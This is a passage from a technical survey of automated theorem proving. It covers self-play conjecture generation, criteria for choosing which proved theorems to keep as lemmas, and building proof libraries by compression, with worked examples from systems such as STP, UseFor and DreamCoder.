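A made-up example from group theory shows how easily a conjecturer can exploit this. Every group has an identity element e, for which e · x = x. Proving e · (e · a) = a takes two applications of this rule. A version with nine copies of e takes nine, but is no deeper. Training offers some protection because the policy soon learns the repeated step. Once that step has probability 0.99, the nine-step proof has a log-likelihood of −0.09 and counts as trivial. The conjecturer then has to find a different kind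 of padding, but a rich enough formal language always has one.

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of steps would remove the reward for padding a proof, but it would also undervalue long proofs that combine ordinary steps in an unusual way.

A better measure wouldn't solve the whole problem, because Minimo's library never grows. Without lemmas, the proof of a deep theorem can be exponentially longer, which makes it far too long for a search of 1,000 expansions to find. Minimo can therefore prove only shallow statements, and the hard ones among them tend to be long. UseFor, which builds on Minimo, and Ota and colleagues' agent both let the prover use its own earlier theorems.

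Bloat is hard to notice because it looks like success on a graph of difficulty or proof length. The other ways in which the loop can fail leave different signs:

| Problem with the conjectures | Sign | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Almost every search succeeds, with steps the policy already favours | The prover practises what it knows |
| Unprovable | Searches keep running out of budget and the share of proved conjectures falls | Most of the computing produces no proof to learn from |
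| Bloated | Statements grow along with their proofs, and the proofs reuse the same few steps | Measured difficulty rises without new ideas |
| Copied | Conjectures match earlier statements once variables have the same names | The prover sees the same problem many times |
| Narrow | Conjectures cluster on a few topics even when the starting points vary | Skill on other topics stagnates or fades |

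The second row covers both false statements and true ones that are too hard. The prover can't easily distinguish them, because in both cases its search runs out of budget. A falling success rate may also mean that the conjectures are getting harder in a useful way.

### Letting people supply part of the loop

A prover can avoid bad conjectures by training on existing theorems instead of generating its own. TacticZero, the prover of Wu and colleagues, takes its statements from a pool of 1,342 theorems in the HOL4 library, using four fifths of them as training problems. It adjusts the reward instead of the problems. A proof earns 15 points if the agent has seldom proved the theorem before and 5 if its record on that theorem is above average, while a failed attempt loses 5. The agent also receives small rewards during an attempt, such as 0.2 points for proving a subgoal.

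TacticZero also stores the proofs it finds. When the agent fails on a theorem it once proved, Wu and colleagues have it replay one of its five most recent proofs of that theorem, so that it doesn't forget proofs it found by luck. Unlike relabelling, this replay doesn't help with theorems the agent has never proved, where only the small intermediate rewards can help.

*Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* (Laurent and Platzer, 2022) describes a system that generates its own problems, but experts write an outline of how to do it. The problems involve loop invariants, which are statements that remain true each time a program goes round a loop. For example, a loop might add y to x and then add 1 to y for as long as y is below 1,000, and we might want to prove that x ≥ y at the end. We can try to show that x ≥ y stays true after each pass. After a pass,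 this condition becomes x + y ≥ y + 1, so we also need x ≥ 1. For x ≥ 1 to stay true, it is enough that y ≥ 0. The invariant combines all three conditions: x ≥ y, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.

The method is to look for the missing assumption whenever a step fails. An expert can write this down without knowing which assumption will work in a given case, and a neural network learns to choose one. A second network, the teacher, writes new problems by making the choices left open in an expert's outline. Each time, the outline sets some random requirements, such as that the loop must contain an "if" statement, and the teacher earns more reward the more of them it meets.

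Laurent and Platzer tested the solver on 132 standard programs without search or backtracking. Choosing at random solved 18.4% of them. A solver trained on problems from an untrained teacher solved 39.7%, and one trained on problems from a trained teacher solved 61.5%. About half of the improvement over chance came from the teacher learning to pose better problems.

Laurent and Platzer's work is weaker evidence for discovery from scratch. The experts' outline was so good that ordinary tree search without learning could solve all 132 problems. The variety in the training problems also came from handwritten requirements, which they acknowledge take a lot of work to write. Because they trained the teacher before the solver, the problems, unlike Minimo's, didn't adapt to what the solver could already do.

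McAllester's MathZero proposal would instead take its problems from concepts. One example is classifying the ways of assigning a colour to each element of a finite set. If we count two assignments as the same whenever renaming the elements turns one into the other, they differ only in how many elements have each colour. Classifying them therefore leads to the idea of a multiset, a collection that can contain the same thing several times. A proposed classification also gives the prover definite statements to prove, namely that the list is complete and that no two entries are the same. This would be a much better source of conjectures than difficulty alone, since padding a statement doesn't help to classify anything. But McAllester sets out only the formal language and the objective, with no trained system, so we don't know whether a prover could get started this way.

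### Self-play from a pretrained model

STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), by Dong and Ma, runs the loop of conjecturing and proving on a far larger scale, starting from language models already trained on mathematics. It works in Lean and in Isabelle, another widely used proof assistant. Minimo's formal language allows a finite number of steps at each point, but Lean and Isabelle allow infinitely many. STP's model therefore writes whole proofs at once, and it must write grammatical conjectures without constrained decoding.

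To generate a conjecture, STP gives its model a seed theorem, the theorem's proof and a lemma from that proof, and asks for a related statement. The model learns this format from pairs of theorems in human libraries that are in the same file and whose proofs share a lemma. In one case the seed was the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, and the model proposed 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n. The new statement is harder but can be proved with similar methods.

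The model then attempts 32 proofs of each conjecture. Dong and Ma select conjectures for further training in several steps:

- Between one and eight of the 32 attempts must succeed, which excludes statements that are too easy and ones that the model can't prove.
- The lemma must appear in the proof, so that the conjecture has a real connection to its seed.
- Of the conjectures that are left, the fifth with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement drop out. This is a filter against bloat.
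- The rest receive weights that make the whole collection resemble the human statements the model hasn't yet proved, so that it doesn't drift towards a few topics.

The bloat filter catches long statements with short proofs. It would not catch the nine copies of e, because the proof gets longer as the statement does. These filters also don't guarantee that a conjecture is worth proving. One conjecture that survived to the last iteration was that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, when the remainder is always 0.

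Still, the results were very good for early 2025. Using 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs in Lean, STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 problems translated from ordinary mathematical language. The previous best was 13.2%, from a method that alternates between attempting a fixed list of statements and training on the successful proofs. Many LeanWorkbook statements are impossible to prove, in some cases because the original problem left out an assumption. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand, found that 13 were unprovable, and estimated from this that the highest possible score is between 38.7% and 68.5%.

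They also show why the fixed list stops working. At one point in the Isabelle experiment, the model made 2.5 million attempts at about 79,000 unproved statements, and 131 of the attempts were correct, so it could learn from fewer than 0.2% of the statements. But it proved at least 47% of the conjectures it had posed itself. These figures measure the gap described in the Goldbach example, and they are strong evidence that a prover can fill it with statements of its own.

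STP tells us less about a prover that has only axioms, because it depends on human theorems. It uses them at the start to learn what a conjecture looks like, and in each round it compares its conjectures with the human statements it has yet to prove. Dong and Ma explain that they had to design the reward carefully to keep the conjectures varied, because they ran more than 50 iterations, compared with Minimo's five. Even so, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) lists among STP's remaining problems a tendency to concentrate on particular topics despite varied seeds. A prover that started from axioms and ran for as long would face the same problem, with no human statements to counteract it.

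### Rewarding conjectures for what they teach

Difficulty is only a proxy for how much a statement helps the prover improve. The prover can fail three out of four attempts at each of two statements, yet learn something useful from only one of them.

The direct approach is to train on new problems and see what happens. A system called SOAR trains a copy of the solver on each group of generated problems and rewards the group according to how much the copy improves on a set of reference problems. This is expensive. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces it with an estimate based on gradients. The gradient for a problem is the direction in which training on it would push the network's parameters. If g is the gradient for a new problem and g_ref the gradient for a reference problem, a small training step of size η on the new problem reduces the error on the reference problem by approximately

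η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two directions agree. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the directions, so a conjecture can't score highly just by having a large gradient. In coding experiments, 200 steps of this method took 95 GPU-hours on average, whereas 20 steps of a reimplementation of SOAR took 109.

In Lean, the conjecturer is given a theorem that the solver has already proved, and the reference gradient comes from the solver's proof of that theorem. The conjecturer soon learned to repeat the theorem with different names. A copy has nearly the same gradient as the original, so it gets an almost perfect score. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were close copies. Under a plain difficulty reward, the figure had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

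Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differs from the original brought copying below 0.5%. With this correction, the system needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove as many of its 3,323 target theorems as it had in 150 iterations with the difficulty reward. The final totals were close, at 2,031 theorems against 2,010, and each method was run only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty. New wording seems to help little unless the conjecture is also useful, and *CompassPlay* still relies on human theorems to define what counts as useful.

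Chen and Li ask what a loop of this kind could achieve in principle. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them only if every prover of the type in question has nearly the same chance of proving both. The conjecturer moves at random from theorems the prover has mastered to neighbouring ones, and the prover trains on those. Their main condition is that the network is well connected, meaning that for every finite set of theorems, at least some fixed fraction of the links from its members lead out of the set. If this holds, and training reliably teaches the prover most of what it practises on, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

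This is encouraging, but Chen and Li point out that the growing collection could consist of closely related theorems, such as increasingly complicated sums. They therefore propose counting the theorems that lie within a few links of something the prover can prove. A prover that knows three theorems from each of two clusters, for example, has far more new mathematics within reach than one that knows six from a single cluster. Their improved conjecturer spreads its choices over neighbours that lead to different regions. This requires an efficient way to find the neighbours of any theorem, which the theory assumes is available.

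## Choosing which theorems to keep as lemmas

A prover that learns from its failed searches soon has far more theorems than it can use. Each one it keeps as a lemma adds an option at every step of every later proof, even when it doesn't help.

This trade-off is easy to calculate for the stack agent of Ota and colleagues. It starts with four actions, so there are 4^11, or about 4.2 million, sequences of 11 actions. Suppose it stores A → A, which takes five actions to prove, and gains a fifth action that pushes it onto the stack. An 11-action proof that included those five steps shrinks to seven actions, and there are only 5^7 = 78,125 sequences of that length, about 54 times fewer. But an 11-action proof that doesn't use A → A stays the same length, and the number of sequences grows to 5^11, or about 49 million, nearly 12 times as many as before. If the agent searched blindly, storing the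 lemma would reduce the average search only if more than about 92% of the 11-action proofs used it.

This count includes sequences with illegal moves. An 11-action proof has to push six formulas and apply MP (the modus ponens action) five times, and each MP needs at least two formulas on the stack. Only 30,618 sequences meet these conditions. Storing A → A reduces that number to 1,280 for a proof that uses it and raises it to 172,032 for one that doesn't, so both the gain and the loss are about half as large as they first seemed.

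The count also doesn't account for the policy. A trained policy can learn to give an irrelevant lemma almost no probability, so the lemma adds very little to the search. A good lemma also doesn't help a policy that hasn't learned when to use it.

### Training on whatever the search reaches

In each search attempt, or episode, the stack agent receives a goal and samples up to seven actions. Whenever the stack holds exactly one formula, that formula is a theorem, whatever the goal was, and the actions so far are its proof. For example, if the goal is A → A and the agent plays Ax1, Ax1, MP, it gets a three-action proof of A → (B → (C → B)) instead.

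Ota and colleagues add such a theorem to a goal buffer, a growing store from which the agent later draws goals at random. They also turn each action in its proof into a training example. For the goal A → (B → (C → B)), they train the policy to play Ax1 when the stack is empty, Ax1 again when it holds one axiom, and MP when it holds two. Minimo also uses hindsight relabelling, but Ota and colleagues apply it at every point in the episode where a single formula is left on the stack.

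Random play fills the buffer at the start. After every 8,192 episodes, the agent trains its policy on the latest examples and then discards them, but it keeps the theorems in the buffer. One generation consists of 25 such rounds, or 204,800 episodes.

Unlike Minimo, this agent never poses conjectures. Its goals are all theorems it has already reached at least once, so it doesn't waste time on false statements, but it finds new theorems only by accident, while trying to prove old ones.

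### Generality and reprovability

At the end of each generation, the agent selects lemmas from the buffer in two stages. The first, a generality filter, removes any theorem that is a special case of another. Replacing A with A → B turns A → A into (A → B) → (A → B), so if both are in the buffer, the filter keeps only A → A. This loses little, because MP automatically finds the substitutions needed to specialize a general lemma in a proof.

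The second stage ranks the remaining theorems by how reliably the current policy can prove them again. If a theorem has been the goal in n episodes and the agent proved it in m of them, its reprovability score is

(m + 1) / (n + 2)

and the theorems with the lowest scores become lemmas. A theorem that the agent proved once in 50 tries scores 2/52, or about 0.04. One that failed in both of its two tries scores 1/4, or 0.25. The raw success rates, 2% and 0%, would put them in the opposite order, even though two failures are very weak evidence that a theorem is hard. The added 1 and 2 correct for this. They give the average estimate of the success rate for someone who began by considering every rate equally likely.

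Theorems that the agent struggles to prove are more useful to keep as lemmas. If the policy can reliably reprove a theorem, it can do so whenever a later proof needs it. But if it succeeds only one time in 50, every proof that depends on the theorem faces the same odds at that step. Storing the theorem as a lemma replaces the whole difficult passage with one action. The score also depends on the existing library, since a theorem that follows quickly from a stored lemma is easy to reprove in the next generation and therefore ranks lower.

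But this correction happens only between generations, and the agent picks up to 20 lemmas at once. If a theorem T is hard to reprove, then D → T, which follows from T by Ax1 and MP, is probably hard too. Neither is a special case of the other, so both can pass the filter and take up two places in the library.

The score has another weakness because goals are drawn at random. The first generation has at most 471 theorems to find, so each is the goal hundreds of times and the scores are reliable. If a later buffer holds 20,000 theorems, each is the goal only about ten times on average. If the agent fails all ten tries at a theorem, that theorem scores 0.08. But a theorem that the agent first reaches in the final round has never been a goal, so it scores 0.5 and has almost no chance of being selected, however hard it is.

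### What the agent found

Ota and colleagues ran six generations and added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 lemmas, for a final library of 38. The number of discovered theorems rose with each generation.

Some increase was inevitable, because even mediocre lemmas would bring many new theorems within reach. With three axioms and 38 lemmas to push, about 14 million sequences of up to seven actions have the right pattern for a proof, compared with 471 at the start. A more informative test is whether the agent discovered any theorems that people care about. It discovered nine of the 30 problems from Kleene's textbook that Poesia and colleagues had collected for Minimo, although Ota and colleagues never gave it the problems as goals.

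GPT-5, a 2025 language model from OpenAI, proved seven of the problems (about 23%) at its highest reasoning setting, which shows that they are not trivial in this formal system. Ota and colleagues don't present this as a fair contest with the agent, and it isn't one, because GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, whereas the agent played more than 1.2 million episodes.

*Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (Wernhard, 2026) describes a search that involves no learning. It enumerated proofs from almost the same three axioms as the agent, using the same combination of modus ponens and unification, with simple rules such as a preference for small formulas. Within a few hours per run, it proved 554 of 1,374 theorems (40%) from the propositional part of Metamath, a large library written by people. The test sets differ, so we can't use the percentages to judge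 which method is better. But because a program can rediscover a good share of elementary human logic without learning, the agent's nine textbook theorems are only modest evidence that its policy or its choice of lemmas was good.

Ota and colleagues' best evidence for the lemmas themselves comes from giving them to language models. GPT-4o and all three versions of GPT-5 that they tested proved more of the textbook problems when the prompt included the agent's lemmas. One theorem that GPT-5 could prove only with this help, even at its highest setting, was A → (¬A → B), which means that anything follows from a statement and its negation. Its proof used two of the lemmas:

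- Thm1: ¬A → (A → B)
- Thm2: (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

Thm1 is a familiar principle with the two assumptions in the other order. Thm2 is Ax2 with an extra assumption D inserted, and looks like padding. Here is a way to prove the theorem with both, again with fresh letters for each formula:

| Action | Formula now on top of the stack |
|---|---|
| Ax1 | P → (Q → P) |
| Thm1 | ¬A → (A → B) |
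| Thm2 | (X → (Y → Z)) → (D → ((X → Y) → (X → Z))) |
| MP | D → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)) |
| Ax2 | (U → (V → W)) → ((U → V) → (U → W)) |
| MP | (D → (¬A → A)) → (D → (¬A → B)) |
| MP | A → (¬A → B) |

The extra D in Thm2 provides a place for the assumption A in the last step. Without Thm2, the same approach needs nine actions, which is over the agent's limit of seven. Without either theorem, it needs 15.

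The example also shows how much depends on the policy. With only the axioms available, about 2.8 million sequences of 15 actions have the right pattern. With the full library of 38 lemmas, about 14 million sequences of seven actions have the right pattern. The lemmas more than halve the length of this proof, but they would make it about five times harder to find by blind search.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can find useful lemmas from axioms alone. It is much weaker evidence for this way of choosing them, because Ota and colleagues didn't compare their 38 lemmas with 38 chosen at random or by another rule. Each model also had only one attempt at each of the 30 problems, so one more success would raise its score by more than three percentage points.

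The results come from one small propositional system, a limitation Ota and colleagues acknowledge. They also set the number of new lemmas in advance, and the sixth generation added none, so we can't tell whether the library would have kept growing usefully.

Each generation starts with an untrained policy because the set of actions has changed. Only the lemmas carry over, and the agent has to relearn how to search. This wastes training, but it makes the experiment easier to interpret, since a later generation's success can't come from a network that has trained for longer.

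Because the agent can't introduce definitions, some of its lemmas are unwieldy. One of them is ((A → (B → C)) → (((A → B) → (A → C)) → D)) → ((A → (B → C)) → D), and the policy has to process it in full whenever it is on the stack.

### Scoring lemmas by their effect on later proofs

Reprovability measures how hard it would be to do without a stored theorem, but not whether any later proof will need it. Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* with UseFor, a system that adds a usefulness test to Minimo's loop of conjecturing and proving. UseFor trains a model from scratch in the same three areas of mathematics.

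UseFor scores a theorem by how often later proofs can reuse it and by how much it raises the likelihood of those proofs. Suppose the policy would produce a proof of a later theorem with probability 0.001 without the lemma and 0.05 with it. The lemma makes the proof 50 times as likely, which is strong evidence of its value even if no other proof uses it.

Kasriel and colleagues report that their model generated many useful theorems, measured by how often proofs used them and by a language model's judgement. Neither measure is fully independent. The first is close to what UseFor rewards in training, so the training partly explains a good result. The second depends on a model trained on a lot of human mathematics, which may rate familiar-looking theorems more highly. A theorem can also look useful without helping anyone prove anything, so Ota and colleagues tested whether their lemmas improved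 language models' proofs.

Before UseFor, Rawson, Wernhard and colleagues (2023) had already measured what a lemma does for a proof. In *Lemmas*, they reran a prover on problems it had already solved, with one extra lemma, and counted how many inference steps this saved. The score ran from 1 for the lemma with the greatest speedup to −1 if the prover could no longer find a proof within its original limit. This score worked better than judging lemmas by how much they shortened the finished proof, probably because a lemma can shorten a proof while making it harder to find.

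Repeating the search for every candidate lemma is slow, so Rawson and colleagues trained a model to predict the score from 51 features of the lemma, the goal and the axioms. They tested the predictions on 312 problems that use only modus ponens with unification, as the stack agent's problems do. Vampire, a leading conventional prover, had up to 30 minutes for each problem. It solved 263 without help and 283 when given the 200 most promising lemmas for each.

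However, the method chooses lemmas for one known goal, whereas a prover that builds its library from axioms has to choose them before its later goals are known.

### Lemma mining in human libraries

Researchers faced much the same choice when they tried to improve the libraries that people had written. A formal library names only a tiny fraction of the statements its proofs derive. Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, has 23,323 named theorems, but checking it involves about 1.7 billion inference steps, each of which derives a statement. Kaliszyk and Urban (2014), in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, searched these unnamed statements for ones that should have had names. The most successful of their scores on the core library of HOL Light, the proof assistant behind Flyspeck, was

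Q = U · D / S

Here D measures the effort of deriving the statement by counting the axioms and named theorems that its derivation goes back to. U counts the named theorems that its uses lead to, and S is the number of symbols in it. Both D and U include repeats. A statement with D = 6, U = 4 and S = 10 scores 4 · 6 / 10 = 2.4.

After choosing the best statement, the program treats it as named and recalculates all the scores. This deals with the problem of T and D → T, because once T has a name, D → T takes very little effort to derive, so its score falls. The stack agent does not recalculate its scores until the next generation.

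D plays much the same role as reprovability, since both measure how much work it takes to do without a lemma, and U measures reuse. Kaliszyk and Urban could therefore compare the two criteria on the 1,954 theorems of HOL Light's core library. Among scores built from U, D and S, the best one without U let automated provers solve 46.5% of the theorems, the best one without D let them solve 52.5%, and the product formula given earlier let them solve 58.8%. A separate program called epcllemma, which also divides a measure of effort by size and ignores reuse, reached 55.7% at its best setting. With only the theorems that people had named, the provers solved 54.5%.

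These percentages are the best available evidence on how the criteria compare, but they don't directly test either newer system, because they combine several prover settings and D counts facts rather than measuring what a trained policy finds difficult. Choosing lemmas by effort and reuse together worked best. Reuse alone did slightly worse than adding no lemmas, and effort alone did much worse or slightly better than adding none, depending on how the program measured effort.

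Another of their methods chose lemmas that would simplify the network of dependencies between theorems. If u theorems each depend on the same d facts, there are u · d links between them. A lemma that follows from the d facts and supports all u theorems replaces these with u + d links. The method produced the simplest network, but the provers solved only 47.3% of the core theorems with its lemmas, possibly because it did not account for how much work each lemma would save.

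Kaliszyk and Urban also took into account that nobody knows how useful a lemma will be until later, which affects any measure of reuse. When they let provers use statements taken from the human proof of the theorem being attempted, the success rate reached 76.5%. Without those statements, it fell to 66.2%. In their strictest test, which used only proofs from earlier in the library, the new lemmas raised the success rate from 61.7% to 64.8%, a real but small gain measured on a tenth of the theorems.

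### What each criterion gets wrong

Selecting lemmas by reprovability keeps theorems that are hard to prove, even if they have no use. The generality filter only partly prevents this, because it can't distinguish Thm2, which has an odd extra assumption but turned out to be helpful, from many similar formulas that nobody will ever need.

Selecting by reprovability will also discard theorems that are easy to prove but needed often. A → A will probably be one of them, since the agent should soon learn its short proof. Yet reproving it uses five of the seven actions in an episode, and storing it would free four of them for the rest of the proof. *REFACTOR* (2024) gives good evidence that such small lemmas matter. It describes a system that extracts new theorems from the human proofs in Metamath. When the researchers rewrote the library's proofs to use these theorems, the ten most frequently used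 accounted for more than 78% of the total saving, and most of those ten had proofs of fewer than ten steps.

Even the generality filter could hurt a richer system. Kaliszyk and Urban describe a theorem that a prover could solve only after receiving some very simple lemmas, such as (−1) · (−1) = 1 and m + (−m) = 0. These are special cases of more general theorems, and they seem to have guided the search better than the general versions. The stack agent mostly avoids this problem because of unification, but in arithmetic, finding the right special case can be a large part of the work.

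Scoring theorems by how often later proofs use them leads to different mistakes. It gives high scores to chains of worthless theorems, such as T₀, "T₀ and T₀", and so on, where the proof of each one uses the one before. It also undervalues recent theorems, which later proofs have had little chance to use, and theorems that are crucial to a single proof. And it can favor whichever lemmas the prover happened to keep early on, because a prover can reuse only the lemmas it already has.

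UseFor's second criterion, the rise in proof likelihood, corrects some of these mistakes. A lemma that is essential to one proof can score well, and a theorem that the policy could easily have reproved scores low however often it is used. But this criterion favours lemmas that are nearly identical to the theorem they help to prove, as in Kaliszyk and Urban's 76.5% result. It also depends on the policy, because a good lemma that the policy can't yet use won't make any proof more likely.

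A growing library doesn't guarantee reuse. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examined LEGO-Prover, a language-model prover that stores lemmas as it works, and found that it used relevant lemmas in individual proofs but did not reuse them across problems.

### How many lemmas to keep

Even with a good ranking, the number of lemmas to keep must be chosen. Kaliszyk and Urban tested this on 1,796 theorems from Flyspeck. With no added lemmas, their provers solved 28.8%. Adding 1,000 or 5,000 made almost no difference, adding 60,000 raised the success rate to 36.8%, and adding all of the roughly one million candidates lowered it to 21.0%. A separate program chose from 32 to about a thousand facts for each proof, which helps explain how the provers could benefit from 60,000 added lemmas.

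Far fewer lemmas may be enough when no program chooses among them. In experiments by Rawson and colleagues with a 100-second limit, Vampire improved by 7% with 25 lemmas per problem and by about 14% with 100. Using 500 lemmas gave no further improvement.

Wernhard gave every problem the same lemmas, which is closer to how a prover that builds a general library would work. The lemmas were theorems whose proofs appeared repeatedly in a large collection of generated proofs, ranked by how much they compressed that collection. The table shows how many of the 1,374 Metamath theorems Vampire and a much simpler prover, leanCoP, proved when given an hour per problem. Where Wernhard tested two lemma sets of the same size, the table gives results for the set with which Vampire proved more theorems.

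| Lemmas added | Solved by Vampire | Solved by leanCoP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 90 |
| 100 | 1,290 | 527 |
| 200 | 1,250 | 505 |
| 1,000 | 1,180 | 557 |
| 4,000 | 1,091 | 601 |
| 12,000 | 1,064 | 609 |

Vampire does best with 100 lemmas and loses most of the benefit by 12,000. It derives and reuses its own lemmas during a search, so extra ones mostly give it more formulas to combine. leanCoP can't reuse what it has proved, and it does best with the largest set. The sets came from different collections of proofs, so they differ in more than size. Still, the right size for a library depends on the prover, and a schedule like the stack agent's 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 would need testing again for any other system.

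## Finding reusable steps by compressing finished proofs

Reprovability, reuse and similar scores rate theorems one at a time. Another way to build a library is to find and name structure that many finished proofs share, as Wernhard did to produce the lemma sets for Vampire and leanCoP. The shared structure can be a theorem or a series of steps that works on many different formulas.

The usual objective is minimum description length. It favours the library that gives the smallest total for

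size of the library + size of the proofs rewritten with the library

Adding a pattern to the library can shorten the proofs, but it always makes the library longer, so a pattern is worth adding only if the proofs shrink by more than the library grows.

Suppose an eight-step pattern occurs five times in a collection of proofs. Writing it out each time takes 40 steps. Storing it takes nine steps, eight for the pattern and one for a header that names it. Each occurrence becomes a one-step call, so the total is 9 + 5 = 14 steps. If the pattern occurs only once, storing it raises the total from 8 steps to 10.

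Naming a pattern of L steps that occurs n times saves (n − 1)(L − 1) − 2 steps, so a two-step pattern must occur at least four times to save any. This is the same as Aryal's condition for naming a claim inside a single proof. Most claims in Mathlib proofs fail that condition, but a pattern that occurs once in each of fifty proofs easily meets it.

### Patterns with gaps

When two proofs share steps, they usually apply them to different formulas, so a useful pattern needs parameters, which are gaps that each use can fill differently.

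*Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, by Wernhard and Zombori, gives a small example that uses only modus ponens and Ax1, the axiom A → (B → A). D(p, q) stands for applying modus ponens to a proof p of X → Y and a proof q of X. A proof drawn as a tree has two branches at each D, and its size is the number of branches. The table shows three ways of writing the same proof.

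| What the library can name | Library | Proof | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | D(Ax1, D(Ax1, D(D(Ax1, Ax1), D(Ax1, Ax1)))) | 10 |
| Exact repeats | K = D(Ax1, Ax1) | D(Ax1, D(Ax1, D(K, K))) | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Patterns with gaps | R(V) = D(Ax1, V) and K = R(Ax1) | R(R(D(K, K))) | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |

K has no gaps, so it proves one theorem, the ordinary lemma A → (B → (C → B)). R is more general because its gap V can hold a proof of any statement X, which R turns into a proof of B → X. A pattern with a gap therefore acts as a lemma with a hypothesis, in this case that X is provable.

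Looking for repeated shapes lets a detour be written more briefly but doesn't remove it. In the example, D(K, K) proves B → (C → B), which is just Ax1, so the whole proof could be D(Ax1, D(Ax1, Ax1)), with a size of 4. Wernhard and Zombori therefore add a step that compares the formulas proved by different library entries and removes redundant ones, which eliminates some detours of this kind.

### Alternating between solving and compressing

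The best-known system to build a library this way writes programs instead of proofs. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, gave their system a few basic operations and a set of tasks, each specified by a handful of examples. It repeats three phases:

- While "awake", it searches for programs that solve the tasks, and a neural network suggests which operations to try.
- In the first "sleep" phase, it looks for common parts in the solutions and adds those that most reduce the description length to its library.
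- In the second, it trains the network on past solutions and on random programs built from the library. Whatever a random program does becomes a task with a known solution, much as in hindsight relabelling.

Sorting a list of numbers was one of the 109 tasks in DreamCoder's list-processing experiment. After six rounds, DreamCoder took less than ten minutes to find a sorting program with only five function calls. The program finds the largest number, then the second largest, and so on, using a learned function for "nth largest" that relies on other learned functions such as "maximum". Written with only the initial operations, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

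The library involves the same trade-off the stack agent faces when it stores A → A. It gives the search more options, and the network makes up for this by steering the search away from unlikely ones.

DreamCoder can also find common structure in programs that look different, because it considers many equivalent ways of rewriting each one. This is how it discovered "map", the operation that applies a function to every item in a list. That case involved about 10^14 possible rewritings. Even with an efficient way of storing them, the method becomes too slow for large collections of long programs.

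Stitch, the system that Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, avoids most of this work by building patterns directly. Consider these three expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) · 2
- 3 + 4 · (3 + x)
- 2 · (3 + x · (2 + 1))

The best pattern here is 3 + α · β, which fits once in each expression. Stitch starts from an empty pattern and fills it in piece by piece. At one point it has "3 + ?", which fits in four places (the second expression contains it twice). The four matching parts contain 24 symbols in total, not counting brackets, so no completion of "3 + ?" can save more than 24. If Stitch has already found a pattern that saves more, it can skip all of those completions.

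This made Stitch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression step while using about a hundredth of the memory, and its libraries compressed the programs about as well or better. Stitch took from a few seconds to a few minutes on collections of several hundred programs. DreamCoder's method could not handle even the simplest of these collections.

### Tactics from a prover's own solutions

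In *Peano*, Poesia and Goodman (2022) applied the idea to formal mathematics. They wrote five sections of beginning algebra from the educational website Khan Academy in a formal language, also called Peano, that allows only finitely many steps at any point. The problems range from evaluating expressions to solving equations such as x · 3 − 1 = 2. The agent had the axioms and a built-in procedure for arithmetic with known numbers, but no worked solutions.

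An agent that only trained a policy on its successful searches learned to solve the first two sections. In the other three, it solved only degenerate equations such as x + 0 = 10. A second agent that could also turn patterns in its own solutions into tactics eventually solved every problem in all five sections. Since the main difference between the agents was the ability to make tactics, this is strong evidence that the tactics were responsible for the improvement.

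The agent finds tactics by anti-unification, which computes the most specific pattern that matches two expressions. Suppose one solution shows that x + 0 = x and uses this to simplify an equation, and another does the same with (x · 3) + 0 = x · 3. The common pattern is a two-step tactic whose two parameters are the expression p in p + 0 = p and the equation to simplify.

To decide which tactics to keep, Poesia and Goodman calculate

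utility = m · (t − 1) / p

where m is the number of places in past solutions where the tactic fits, t is its number of steps, and p is its number of parameters. A two-step tactic with two parameters that fits in 30 places scores 30 · 1 / 2 = 15. The formula counts the steps saved, like description length, but it has no charge for storing the tactic. Instead, it marks down tactics with many parameters, and the agent keeps every tactic that scores above a threshold. It then rewrites its old solutions with the new tactics before it trains the policy again, so later tactics can build on earlier ones.

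An agent choosing at random among the axioms would solve one simple equation with a probability of about 10^−12. Adding 18 learned tactics gives the agent more choices at each step, but it shortens the solution to three steps, which raises the probability to about 10^−6.

The tactics also helped a new agent learn. Poesia and Goodman sorted the problems by how many tactics their solutions used, fewest first, and an agent trained in this order learned faster than the original agent, which had seen the problems in random order.

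These tactics are fixed sequences of steps, so they can't express an instruction such as "keep simplifying until nothing changes". They also aren't theorems. When a tactic proves the same fact about one number after another, the agent doesn't go on to state the general theorem this suggests. The agent learned from its own solutions, but people chose the problems from a curriculum designed to build each skill on the last.

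### Compressing a library that people wrote

A library of theorems is already a compressed set of proofs, and Wernhard and Zombori study Metamath's library this way. They treat it as a grammar, a list of named patterns in which each pattern can use earlier ones. Expanding all the names gives the full proofs. Among the 27,233 theorems they examined from the library, the median proof has an expanded size of about 3 × 10^54.

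Their measure of what an entry contributes is its save-value, the amount by which the library would grow without it. If each gap occurs once in the pattern, this is

uses · (size − parameters) − size

In the table above, R has size 2 and one parameter, and the library and proof use it three times. Its save-value is 3 · (2 − 1) − 2 = 1, which is the difference between the totals of 8 and 7.

To compare human and automatic compression, Wernhard and Zombori took 17 well-known theorems whose expanded proofs have a combined size of 5 × 10^22. Their program repeatedly found the most frequent pairs of neighbouring symbols in the proof trees, named each one, and later removed the names that saved nothing. This reduced the total size to 3,017. Naming only exact repeats reduced it to 21,472, so most of the further reduction came from naming patterns with gaps.

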